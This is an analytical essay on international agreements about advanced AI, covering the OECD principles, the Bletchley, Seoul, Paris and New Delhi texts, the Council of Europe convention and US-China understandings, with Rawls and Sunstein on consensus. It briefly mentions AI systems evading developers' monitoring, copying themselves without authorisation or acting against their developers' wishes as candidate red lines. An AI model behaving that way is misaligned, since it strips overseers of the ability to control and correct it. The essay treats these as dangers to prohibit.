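# Building international consensus on principles for advanced AI, and the incentives to close its gaps

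## The agreements that exist and the words used for them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts in which governments, international organisations or companies jointly set out how people should build and use the technology. The first to win wide support among governments came in 2019 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy market democracies. Others have followed almost every year since, and nearly all are voluntary.

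Several of the later texts deal with advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and the successors that developers expect to build. Many documents call these systems "frontier AI". A single general-purpose system can draft a contract, write and run software, interpret an X-ray and plan a series of steps towards a goal. A system that counted as advanced in 2023 no longer does in 2026, which gives negotiators one reason to prefer general words to lists of particular abilities.

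The White House now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI. President Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, but an American document about "SI incidents" concerns AI in general.

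Governments negotiate with each other about advanced AI because its uses and harms cross borders. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the leading systems, and people almost anywhere can use them over the internet. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations around the world and had broken into a few. The governments of the countries where those organisations were based had no authority over how Anthropic trained or safeguarded its model, and the American government had no authority over the attackers.

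The benefits of AI also cross borders. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant built on a model from the American company OpenAI. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 patient visits, Penda and OpenAI found that these clinicians made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues without the assistant, but found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared. Penda did not have to train its own model, but it depends on a foreign company for access and price. This is why poorer countries often care at least as much about sharing AI as about restraining it.

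### Five forms of agreement

An agreement on AI can take five forms, which differ in how specific the text is and in what happens to a party that ignores it. A text is specific to the extent that an outsider could tell whether a party had complied in a given case. The idea of keeping AI under human control appears in all five forms, but it means something rather different in each.

A **principle** is a general statement of how people should develop or use AI, which leaves the parties to decide what it requires in a given case. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Few people would object to that statement, which leaves open which human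 should have control, whether someone who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it has any control, and whether the duty falls on the developer or the user. The OECD governments were a little more specific when they revised their principles in 2024, saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. But they added "as appropriate", which each government interprets for itself. A government that ignores a principle can expect criticism but few other consequences.

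A **commitment** is a promise by a named government or company to do a specified thing, whether or not the promise is legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would regard a model's risks as intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company could apply this to human control by making a model's ability to evade its developers' monitoring one of its thresholds, and it would then have promised to hold back such a model. The Seoul promises are much more specific than Xi's sentence, although each company sets its own thresholds. A company that breaks its promise risks its reputation and may be liable under consumer law if it has misled customers, but the Seoul text contains no penalty.

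A **technical standard** specifies a method, measurement or design in enough detail for engineers to test whether a product or organisation meets it. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published one in 2024 on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers how an operator observes a system's state, how control passes from the machine to a person, the resources the handover uses, and how to check that it works. This makes "human control" something a laboratory could examine. Following the standard is voluntary, but a buyer can write a standard into a contract, and a legislature can attach legal advantages to one. Under the European Union (EU) AI Act, for example, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

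A **red line** is a specific act or system property that the parties agree to prohibit outright, without weighing costs against benefits. The closest the United States and China have recently come to a red line on human control is an understanding from the same Shenzhen meeting, which the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview, he described the understanding more broadly as human involvement in *any* military decision that AI makes. That would cover even routine decisions such as supply schedules, while a rule limited to major operations might not cover an individual drone strike.

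The understanding was also left out of any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. By comparison, governments adopted a protocol in 1995 that bans the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which is a red line in the full sense because a treaty names the prohibited act.

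A **treaty** is a written agreement between states or international organisations that binds them under international law, though its terms need not be precise. The example on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that those states drafted it over two years with the EU and eleven outside countries, including the United States. Its central duty on human control is broad. Each party must have "transparency and oversight requirements" for AI systems, suited to the context and the risk, and must decide for itself what those requirements are. A party that fails to do so breaks international law, but the convention provides no court, and the other parties can respond under it only through reports, meetings and negotiation.

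Each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's main duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other measures. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that the EU and Norway chose to apply the duties directly, while Ukraine chose other measures.

Treaties also bind in stages. A government signs to show that it intends to join, but it accepts the full duties only when it ratifies, usually after a vote at home. Those duties begin only when the treaty enters into force. This convention first needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then a waiting period of about three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).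 Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification on 23 October 2026, so the convention was not yet in force.

Precise wording and legal force therefore do not always go together. The Council of Europe wrote a binding text in general terms, while the nearest thing to a prohibition agreed between China and the United States rests on a minister's account in a television interview.

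### The main instruments

The number of parties to a voluntary declaration can grow after its adoption, because governments can add their names later. For the declaration that closed the New Delhi summit of February 2026, The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave an initial total of 88. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh. Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the number to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). These totals include international organisations such as the EU.

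The understandings between the United States and China are harder to tabulate because they came out of three meetings in one year. In May, in Beijing, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, in Washington, they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and each published its own account. China's account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue", while the White House fact sheet refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Both describe its purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The third was the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

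The table is current as of the start of December 2026. Party numbers are from the time of adoption unless the entry gives another date.

| Instrument | Parties | Legal force | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019, revised May 2024 | 47 governments and the EU together, at the 2024 revision | Not binding | Five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy |
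| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, November 2021 | All 193 member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency; the United States was not then a member | Not binding; members report on their progress | Human rights and human oversight; no use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| G7 Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct, October 2023 | Seven large industrial democracies and the EU, which invite developers to follow the code | Voluntary | Eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing, security and public reporting |
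| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Not binding | Recognises that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm; cooperation on understanding the risks |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies; others joined later | Voluntary | Published risk thresholds, and no development or deployment of a model whose risks stay above them |
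| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, adopted May 2024, open for signature since September 2024 | 21 signatories; one ratification, by the EU (23 October 2026) | Binding on parties once in force; not in force on 23 October 2026 | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 signatories by the count of The Week, including China and India; the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign | Not binding | Safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI |
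| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations (24 February 2026), including the United States and China | Not binding | Wider access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and security, through voluntary initiatives |
| US-China understandings, May, September and November 2026 | The two governments | No binding text published | A dialogue on AI, a channel for incidents and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |

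### Three kinds of gap

An agreement can fall short of its purpose because of what its text leaves out, who doesn't join, or what the parties do after joining. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to name each one separately.

An **omission** is a matter that bears on an agreed text's stated purpose but that the text does not address. Leaving copyright out of an agreement on military AI is therefore not an omission. In New Delhi the endorsers described "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as foundational to building trust. Yet the declaration, as the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduces it, contains nothing on keeping AI under human control or on its military use. The absence of human control is an omission, since people can hardly trust a system to be secure if they do not know whether anyone can stop it.

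A **participation gap** is the absence from an agreement of states or companies whose conduct it needs to cover. China, where several leading developers of advanced AI are based, is not among the 21 signatories of the Council of Europe's convention. The size of the gap depends far more on who is missing than on how many are, so San Marino's signature does little to make up for China's absence. A government can also participate only partly. The United States signed in September 2024 but has not ratified, so it would not be bound even if the convention entered into force tomorrow.

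A **performance gap** is the difference between what a party promised and what it did. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. One of them, Elon Musk's company xAI, had only a draft ready that month. It promised a revised version within three months and published its finished framework in August. That gap was easy to measure because the companies had specified a document and a date. There is usually much less to measure when a party has agreed only to a principle. For example, a government that has promised to keep AI "under human control", but has never defined control, can go on claiming that it has kept its word.

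## What counts as consensus

On 20 February 2026, the day before India published the New Delhi Declaration, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters there was "huge consensus" on the text. eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026) reports that more than 70 signatories had already joined and that the government was delaying the declaration by a day, hoping to pass 80. Vaishnaw would not give details of the declaration, so reporters knew the number of signatories before they knew its contents.

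In diplomacy, consensus usually means that the parties that matter accept a common text or rule and none of them maintains an objection to it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC define the word similarly and add that consensus need not be unanimous. Parties can reach consensus without agreeing on why the text is right. Judging a claim of consensus requires knowing who accepted what wording, why they accepted it, and what happens to a party that later acts against it.

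### Who has accepted

Unanimity requires every party to say yes. All 28 countries at the Bletchley summit of 2023 did so, although the British hosts had chosen whom to invite. Absence of objection is easier to achieve because parties can simply stay silent. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI this way in March 2024, without a vote. A delegation that stays silent may agree with the text, not care about it, or think it too weak to be worth opposing.

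India left the New Delhi Declaration open, so a government that disliked it could simply not sign. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text when India announced the result. The Indian state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) described the outcome as a "broad-based global consensus", but roughly thirty participating countries were missing. Some may have objected on principle and others may just have been slow, and it is impossible to tell from the number of endorsers alone.

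Even that number appears as 88, 89 or 91, because governments kept joining after India announced the result. The two organisations in each total are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances rural projects. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the figure as "89 countries and the EU", which is probably the same 91 with IFAD left out.

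For advanced AI, the presence of both the United States and China on the list matters much more than whether the count is 88 or 91. But even a major power's signature is weak evidence of how much it took part. According to TIME, China endorsed the declaration but was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

### Why they accepted

Two governments can sign the same sentence for reasons that would later lead them to behave very differently. The best-known description of this kind of agreement is the American philosopher John Rawls's **overlapping consensus**, in which people accept the same principles, each for moral reasons of their own. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) imagined a democracy with three outlooks. Religious believers support basic liberties because their faith teaches toleration. Followers of Kant or Mill do so because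 these liberties follow from a broader moral theory. The remaining citizens have no broader theory and find the political values convincing in themselves. All three groups support the liberties on moral grounds rather than merely putting up with them.

Rawls contrasted this with a **modus vivendi**, a bargain that lasts only while the balance of power does. His typical case is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would not be in its interest, and each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Similarly, Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only where neither side could win.

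An outsider could not tell these two arrangements apart by watching the parties comply. Rawls's test is to ask what each party would do if it became dominant. Suppose that two governments agree not to train AI systems beyond a certain level of capability until both know how to control them, and that one of them then pulls two years ahead. If it still observes the limit, it probably accepted the limit on its merits. If it drops the limit, the agreement was a modus vivendi. But nobody can run this test until power has shifted, and by then the result comes too late to be of much use.

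Rawls's idea also does not transfer easily to states. He was writing about the citizens of a single constitutional democracy, who can draw on a shared tradition of democratic thought, and he mentioned relations between states only as a possible later extension of the theory. The United States and China share no such tradition, and both signing a declaration would be far from enough to show an overlapping consensus between them.

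Rawls himself thought that a modus vivendi could grow into an overlapping consensus over generations, as people came to value principles they had first accepted out of weakness. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* goes further, arguing that a bargain between self-interested parties in a democracy can be robustly stable without any such moral growth. It draws on formal models in which parties keep to democratic rules because doing so serves them. These models concern democracies too, so they support only a guess about states. Arms control provides some direct evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, each fearing the other, agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. The agreement held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, a decade after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Rawls would expect a modus vivendi to end this way, but thirty years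 of mutual restraint on advanced AI would be a great success.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes an **incompletely theorised agreement** as one in which people agree on a practice or rule without settling the theory behind it. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of laws that protect endangered species. Supporters can pass such a law together even if one believes that people have duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will turn out to be a medicine. Unlike Rawls, who requires each party to have moral grounds for its acceptance, Sunstein allows agreements to include people who have no worked-out grounds at all.

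Sunstein also noticed that agreements can be incomplete in more than one direction. People who all condemn murder may still disagree about abortion, because their shared principle doesn't settle the case. People who share a moderately general rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, may disagree about both the theory of equality behind it and whether it permits affirmative action. And people who agree that a 60 mph speed limit applies to a particular driver may have no theory of punishment. Sunstein was most interested in agreements like the one on the speed limit, which settle an outcome. Most international texts on AI are much closer to the agreement on murder, which states a principle but leaves disputed cases unsettled.

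### Whether agreement must wait for a shared ethics

The ideas of Rawls and Sunstein support an argument for thin agreement, which runs as follows:

Premise 1: Parties with different values can accept the same rule.

Premise 2: A rule can guide the conduct of the parties that accept it even if their reasons for accepting it differ.

Conclusion: Governments can agree on rules for AI without first agreeing on ethics.

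Human rights provide the best evidence for the first premise. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI and asked which principles an AI system should follow when people disagree about morality. He pointed out that some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights tend to make people better off. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But many more people accept rights against being harmed than rights to be provided with something, such as health care. The first premise is therefore true of some rules and doubtful for others, and it seems to hold best for prohibitions.

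Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, also applied Sunstein's idea to AI, using it to address a dispute among researchers. One camp worked mainly on present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other on more distant dangers from far more capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two could still support the same policies. For example, both had reason to oppose AI-generated disinformation, because it deceives people today and weakens a society's ability to reason about later dangers. This argument is persuasive for researchers, who risk little more than influence and funding if a colleague gets her way. But a government that accepts a limit on AI may be risking its security, so the example gives only modest support to the hope that rival governments will accept the same rule.

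The second premise depends heavily on how precise the rule is. Drivers can follow a speed limit without knowing why it exists, because "60" leaves them nothing to interpret. When a rule is vaguer, the parties' reasons for accepting it can affect how they apply it. Suppose three governments agree to keep "meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons. The first fears a technical error, the second fears that its generals will escape political supervision, and the third believes that only a person may morally decide to kill. All three will reject a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they may disagree about a system that reads radar data and gives a president ninety seconds to approve its recommendation. The first government might welcome this system if it made fewer mistakes than human analysts. The second might accept it because the president, not a general, decides. The third could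 well object that ninety seconds is too short for a person to make a real decision.

Rawls saw a version of this problem. He held that people who share principles also need shared guidelines for inquiry and for assessing evidence, because otherwise they have no agreed way to tell whether anyone has satisfied the principles. Without such guidelines, he wrote, agreement on a conception of justice is "not an effective agreement at all". With a speed limit, a radar gun and a traffic court settle whether a driver has complied. So the conclusion holds, but only for rules precise enough to apply without going back to first principles, and for rules that come with somebody the parties trust to apply them.

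Agreement does not make a rule good, even if the rule is precise and everyone follows it. Sunstein wrote that the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not agree on whether punishment should match what an offender deserves or deter future crime, so they started from the average of past sentences. That gave judges a workable rule, but Sunstein conceded that it may also have carried over any ignorance and prejudice in past judges' decisions.

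### When shared words hide disagreement

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology at Oxford, doubts that the existing principles amount to a useful consensus. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) warned against celebrating a consensus on high-level principles that "hide deep political and normative disagreement". He argues that AI developers lack several things that doctors have. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards that can hold them to account. An AI company's first duty is often to its shareholders,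 and when a principle such as fairness conflicts with revenue, an engineer who chooses fairness has no profession to support that choice.

Gabriel accepted much of this. He did not object to parties endorsing a principle for different reasons, since that is how an overlapping consensus works. But he was troubled that they also disagreed about what the principles meant and to whom they applied. Some people, for instance, think that "fairness" requires only an unbiased procedure, while others think that it also covers who gains and who loses from the technology. He concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". He argued that one would emerge only if people from many cultures took part in making the principles, the principles gave concrete guidance, and people continued to endorse them after seeing them in practice.

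One reply to Mittelstadt is that vague words can be a deliberate and sensible first step. Sunstein observed that lawmakers in the United States have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing only that regulation must be "feasible" or "reasonable", and have left the agency to work out what that means. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also described agreement on abstractions like "freedom of speech" as crucial to making constitutions. People who could never have agreed on a list of permitted speech agreed on the phrase, and courts have been deciding what it covers ever since.

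The reply is a good one for national politics but much weaker between states, because it requires an agency or court with the authority to decide what the words mean. The international principles on AI have no such body, so two governments can move further apart while both claim to honour the same text. Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine also depends on this kind of authority. Vague principles work in medicine, but other people there have the power to tell a doctor that she has broken them.

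Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in the agreements they recommended. Such agreements are *brittle* because the parties never examine their underlying disagreement. They may not know where their agreement stops, and it can break suddenly when AI changes and a new question comes up. The agreements are also stopgaps, and people who settle quickly on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them all to prefer another. For Stix and Maas, the worst outcome is an agreement on vague principles such as "responsible AI development", because the parties give up the chance to argue out their differences and get no usable policy in return.

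They proposed to avoid vagueness by tying any such agreement to concrete policies, like a certification scheme with named safety tests. On the stopgap problem, they replied that waiting is also risky, since political attitudes may harden and make a later agreement more difficult. They admitted that this assumes both that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper disputes will not end soon. The pace of AI since 2021 has made the urgency easier to defend, but it has made the brittleness problem worse. A rule that governments write for today's chatbots may fail when companies release agents that work unsupervised for days. Review dates would help, because they make the parties re-examine a rule before a crisis forces them to.

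### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States and China both accepted a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or by accident. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, stressed that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, while the American delegation promoted its new institute for testing AI models. The declaration was compatible with both positions and left each government free to classify risks according to its own circumstances.

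This was an incompletely theorised agreement about a danger, with almost nothing on what to do about it. Thin as it was, the agreement had a small but real result. The governments backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and each could nominate an expert to advise on it. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, went further and agreed with leading companies on a role for governments in testing models before release. China's absence does not show that it would have refused, because Britain had reserved part of the summit for like-minded countries.

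The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 had more signatories than earlier ones but reflected a weaker consensus. According to The Wire, 61 countries backed it, including China, France and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The closest thing to an American explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and objected to foreign governments increasing pressure on American technology companies. The British prime minister's office said it could not agree to every part of the statement. A government spokesperson added that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security.

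The two governments therefore refused for conflicting reasons. Vance wanted less international governance, while Britain complained that the statement was not clear enough about it. No single change of wording could have answered both complaints, yet both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

They did so although the American position had not softened. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Comparing the two texts suggests how he could say this on Friday and his government could endorse a declaration on Saturday.

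| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International governance | Calls for coordination in international governance; reaffirms plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Does not use the word "governance" or mention the UN; promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Safety | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy; praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits | Does not use the word "safety"; recognises security and "industry-led voluntary measures" |
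| Environment | AI should be sustainable "for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Rights and equality | Refers to human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Mentions none of these |
| Market power | Favours avoiding market concentration | Favours wider access to AI and affordable systems |

The New Delhi text, as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, also uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than a thousand words. Its endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives, which in diplomatic language commits them to nothing. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. The drafters had finished most of it well before the summit, and India spent the extra day collecting endorsements. A revised draft dated 10 February, available as the Council of the EU's *AI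 Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final text nearly word for word, with a blank for the number of countries.

These changes probably made the declaration acceptable to Washington, but the texts are not proof of it. India's role as host may also have mattered. The Oman Observer reported that the United States signed a separate declaration with India on the Friday, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A government courting India had a reason to sign India's summit text as well. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the same administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organisations, which suggests that it cared about what a text might lead to as well as its tone.

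Britain's signature is harder to explain by the declaration's wording. If Britain declined to sign in Paris because the statement was too vague on governance and too thin on security, it should have liked the New Delhi declaration even less, since that has one short section on security and nothing on governance. Perhaps Britain judged that a text with so little in it was not worth a second dispute, or preferred not to stand apart once the United States had joined. Either would be an ordinary diplomatic reason that involved no convergence of views on AI.

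Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, was harsher. In Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, she called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American endorsement as a sign that industry approved of the agenda. She is right that we learn little from an endorsement when the text requires nothing. But her inference is too hasty, because the same reasoning would count against any text the United States signs, and an agreement on advanced AI without the United States would have an enormous participation gap. A fairer complaint is that the drafters secured American participation by leaving things out, and that nobody yet knows whether participation on those terms will lead to a firmer agreement.

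### Red lines and the price of precision

According to Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, judges who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Diplomats usually do the opposite, retreating from disputed particulars to an abstraction that everyone can sign. Some campaigners want governments to try the judges' method on AI by leaving the general principles alone and prohibiting a few specific things.

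The most prominent attempt is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures and more than 70 organisations backed it at the launch, but the governments that would have to make the agreement did not. The public figures included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, several other Nobel laureates, former heads of state and government such as Mary Robinson of Ireland, and a few senior employees of AI companies, who signed as individuals.

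The signatories of the call have endorsed the idea of red lines, but not a specific list. The organisers offer examples of what could be prohibited, including giving AI control over nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and allowing systems to copy themselves without authorisation, but the call does not settle what the red lines should be. This consensus is therefore like the agreement that murder is wrong, and Mittelstadt's objection applies to it too. Signatories who worry about surveillance and those who worry about runaway systems could disagree as soon as somebody drafted an actual prohibition.

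Governments may be less willing to sign a narrower text, and there is some evidence for this. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action on military AI in The Hague in 2023. About the same number endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul the following year, but China, which mattered most along with the United States, did not.

Two older weapons bans are equally precise, though, and the United States, China and Russia have joined only one of them. All three are parties to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. None has joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, although more than 160 other states have. The difference is better explained by what each ban required armies to give up. No army had come to depend on blinding lasers, while several large ones regarded landmines as essential to defending their borders.

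Even a specific rule can attract nearly every government if breaking it has no consequences. All of UNESCO's members, including several that use AI to watch their own populations, adopted its 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. So a government weighing a red line probably considers first what it would have to give up, and then whether anyone could force it to. If so, the most promising AI red lines concern things that no government yet depends on, such as systems that copy themselves beyond their operators' control, while red lines on established practices like surveillance will lose signatories as soon as someone proposes to enforce them.

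This also gives governments a reason to hurry, because a system becomes harder to give up as armies and companies build it into their work. By the start of December 2026, a few weeks before the campaigners' deadline, governments had not concluded a general agreement on red lines. The closest the two leading powers had come was the unwritten understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

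## What the agreed principles leave out

Researchers have compared statements of AI principles since at least 2018, mainly to find out whether the world was converging on a common ethics. Most of the statements came from companies, professional bodies and single governments, so the researchers' counts are only indirect evidence of what agreements between states contain. But the people who prepare such agreements have drawn on this research. Ienca and Vayena (2020), who had worked on the best-known count, mapped the existing guidelines for the committee that laid the groundwork for the Council of Europe's convention. If researchers missed a subject, agreements between states were therefore a little more likely to leave it out too.

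### The counts so far

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 AI ethics documents by searching Google and existing lists until April 2019, then grouped the relevant passages into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

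Jobin and colleagues called this a global convergence, but they found that the documents disagreed about what the five principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Some documents took transparency to mean publishing source code, while others wanted developers to disclose a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Few defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it fell to the developer, the designer or the whole industry. Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, collecting larger and more varied data can make a system less biased, but this is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data.

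Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard reached a similar result in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which compares 36 prominent documents. One of their eight common themes, human control of technology, appeared in about two-thirds of the documents. At the time this mostly meant that someone refused a loan by a computer could ask a person to review the decision, or could opt out of automated decisions altogether. Developers' ability to stop a system that was acting against their wishes would also count as human control, although it is a very different issue.

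The largest of these studies, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), reviewed 200 documents. They dated from 2014 to 2022 and came from 37 countries, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*. The study identified at least 17 recurring principles. Privacy, transparency and accountability were again prominent, while truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights got little attention, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*. Truthfulness and intellectual property became public controversies almost as soon as chatbots reached a mass audience in late 2022, just as the sample ended. How often a principle appeared was therefore a poor guide to what people would soon argue about.

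Nearly all the documents in these studies predate the systems that governments worry about today. In the newest count, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (August 2026), Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies for their goals, methods and principles. Of these, 71 supported national AI research and 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI, but only 23 made human rights a goal. Fifty-nine aimed to make their country a leader in AI, though not all of them can succeed.

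Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of "ethics washing" in the difference between 68 and 23, because governments can adopt ethical language without committing to anything that would make it effective. The warning seems right, although a government may protect human rights through its constitution and see no need to repeat them in an AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin raise a similar caveat about national security. Only 15 strategies include it as a goal, but governments often deal with it in separate defence plans.

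### What a count cannot show

A count gives every document the same weight. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 well-known guidelines and recorded which of 22 issues each one covered. Microsoft's 75-word list of principles covered six, and a 108,092-word guide from the engineering association IEEE covered 18. The Beijing AI Principles, which China's science ministry backs, covered 13 issues in 766 words, while the guidelines from the European Commission's experts covered nine in more than 16,000. This difference doesn't show that AI ethics is in a better state in China than in Europe.

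Hagendorff paid more attention to omissions than the other reviewers did, and several that he identified still matter. Only two of the 22 guidelines dealt with hidden harms, such as energy use or the reliance on low-paid workers to label data. Only three called for protecting whistleblowers. Hardly any discussed political abuse of AI through automated propaganda or faked videos, and none mentioned the industry's funding of university research on AI.

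The best-known omission identified in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* is more doubtful than the others. An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, said that no guideline discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. It called this omission "the most striking aspect" of what was missing. The later journal version said that leaving out AGI was justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative".

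But some of the 22 guidelines do cover advanced AI. The OpenAI Charter is almost entirely about AGI, and the Asilomar principles, which a group of researchers and technologists drew up in 2017, call for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves. The Beijing principles encourage research into the risks of AGI and superintelligence. Hagendorff's table had no row for the subject, and Tidjon and Khomh (2022) repeated his finding two years later in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*.

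Even the newest study, by Faveri and Bhasin, has the same difficulty. They suggest that future researchers also look for AI safety frameworks, so readers cannot tell from the 2026 count how many governments have considered them. Automated searches have the opposite problem of finding too much. Tidjon and Khomh searched 100 documents for word fragments such as "safe" and "secur". These would also match "safeguards" and "social security", so this kind of search can count text that is not about AI safety.

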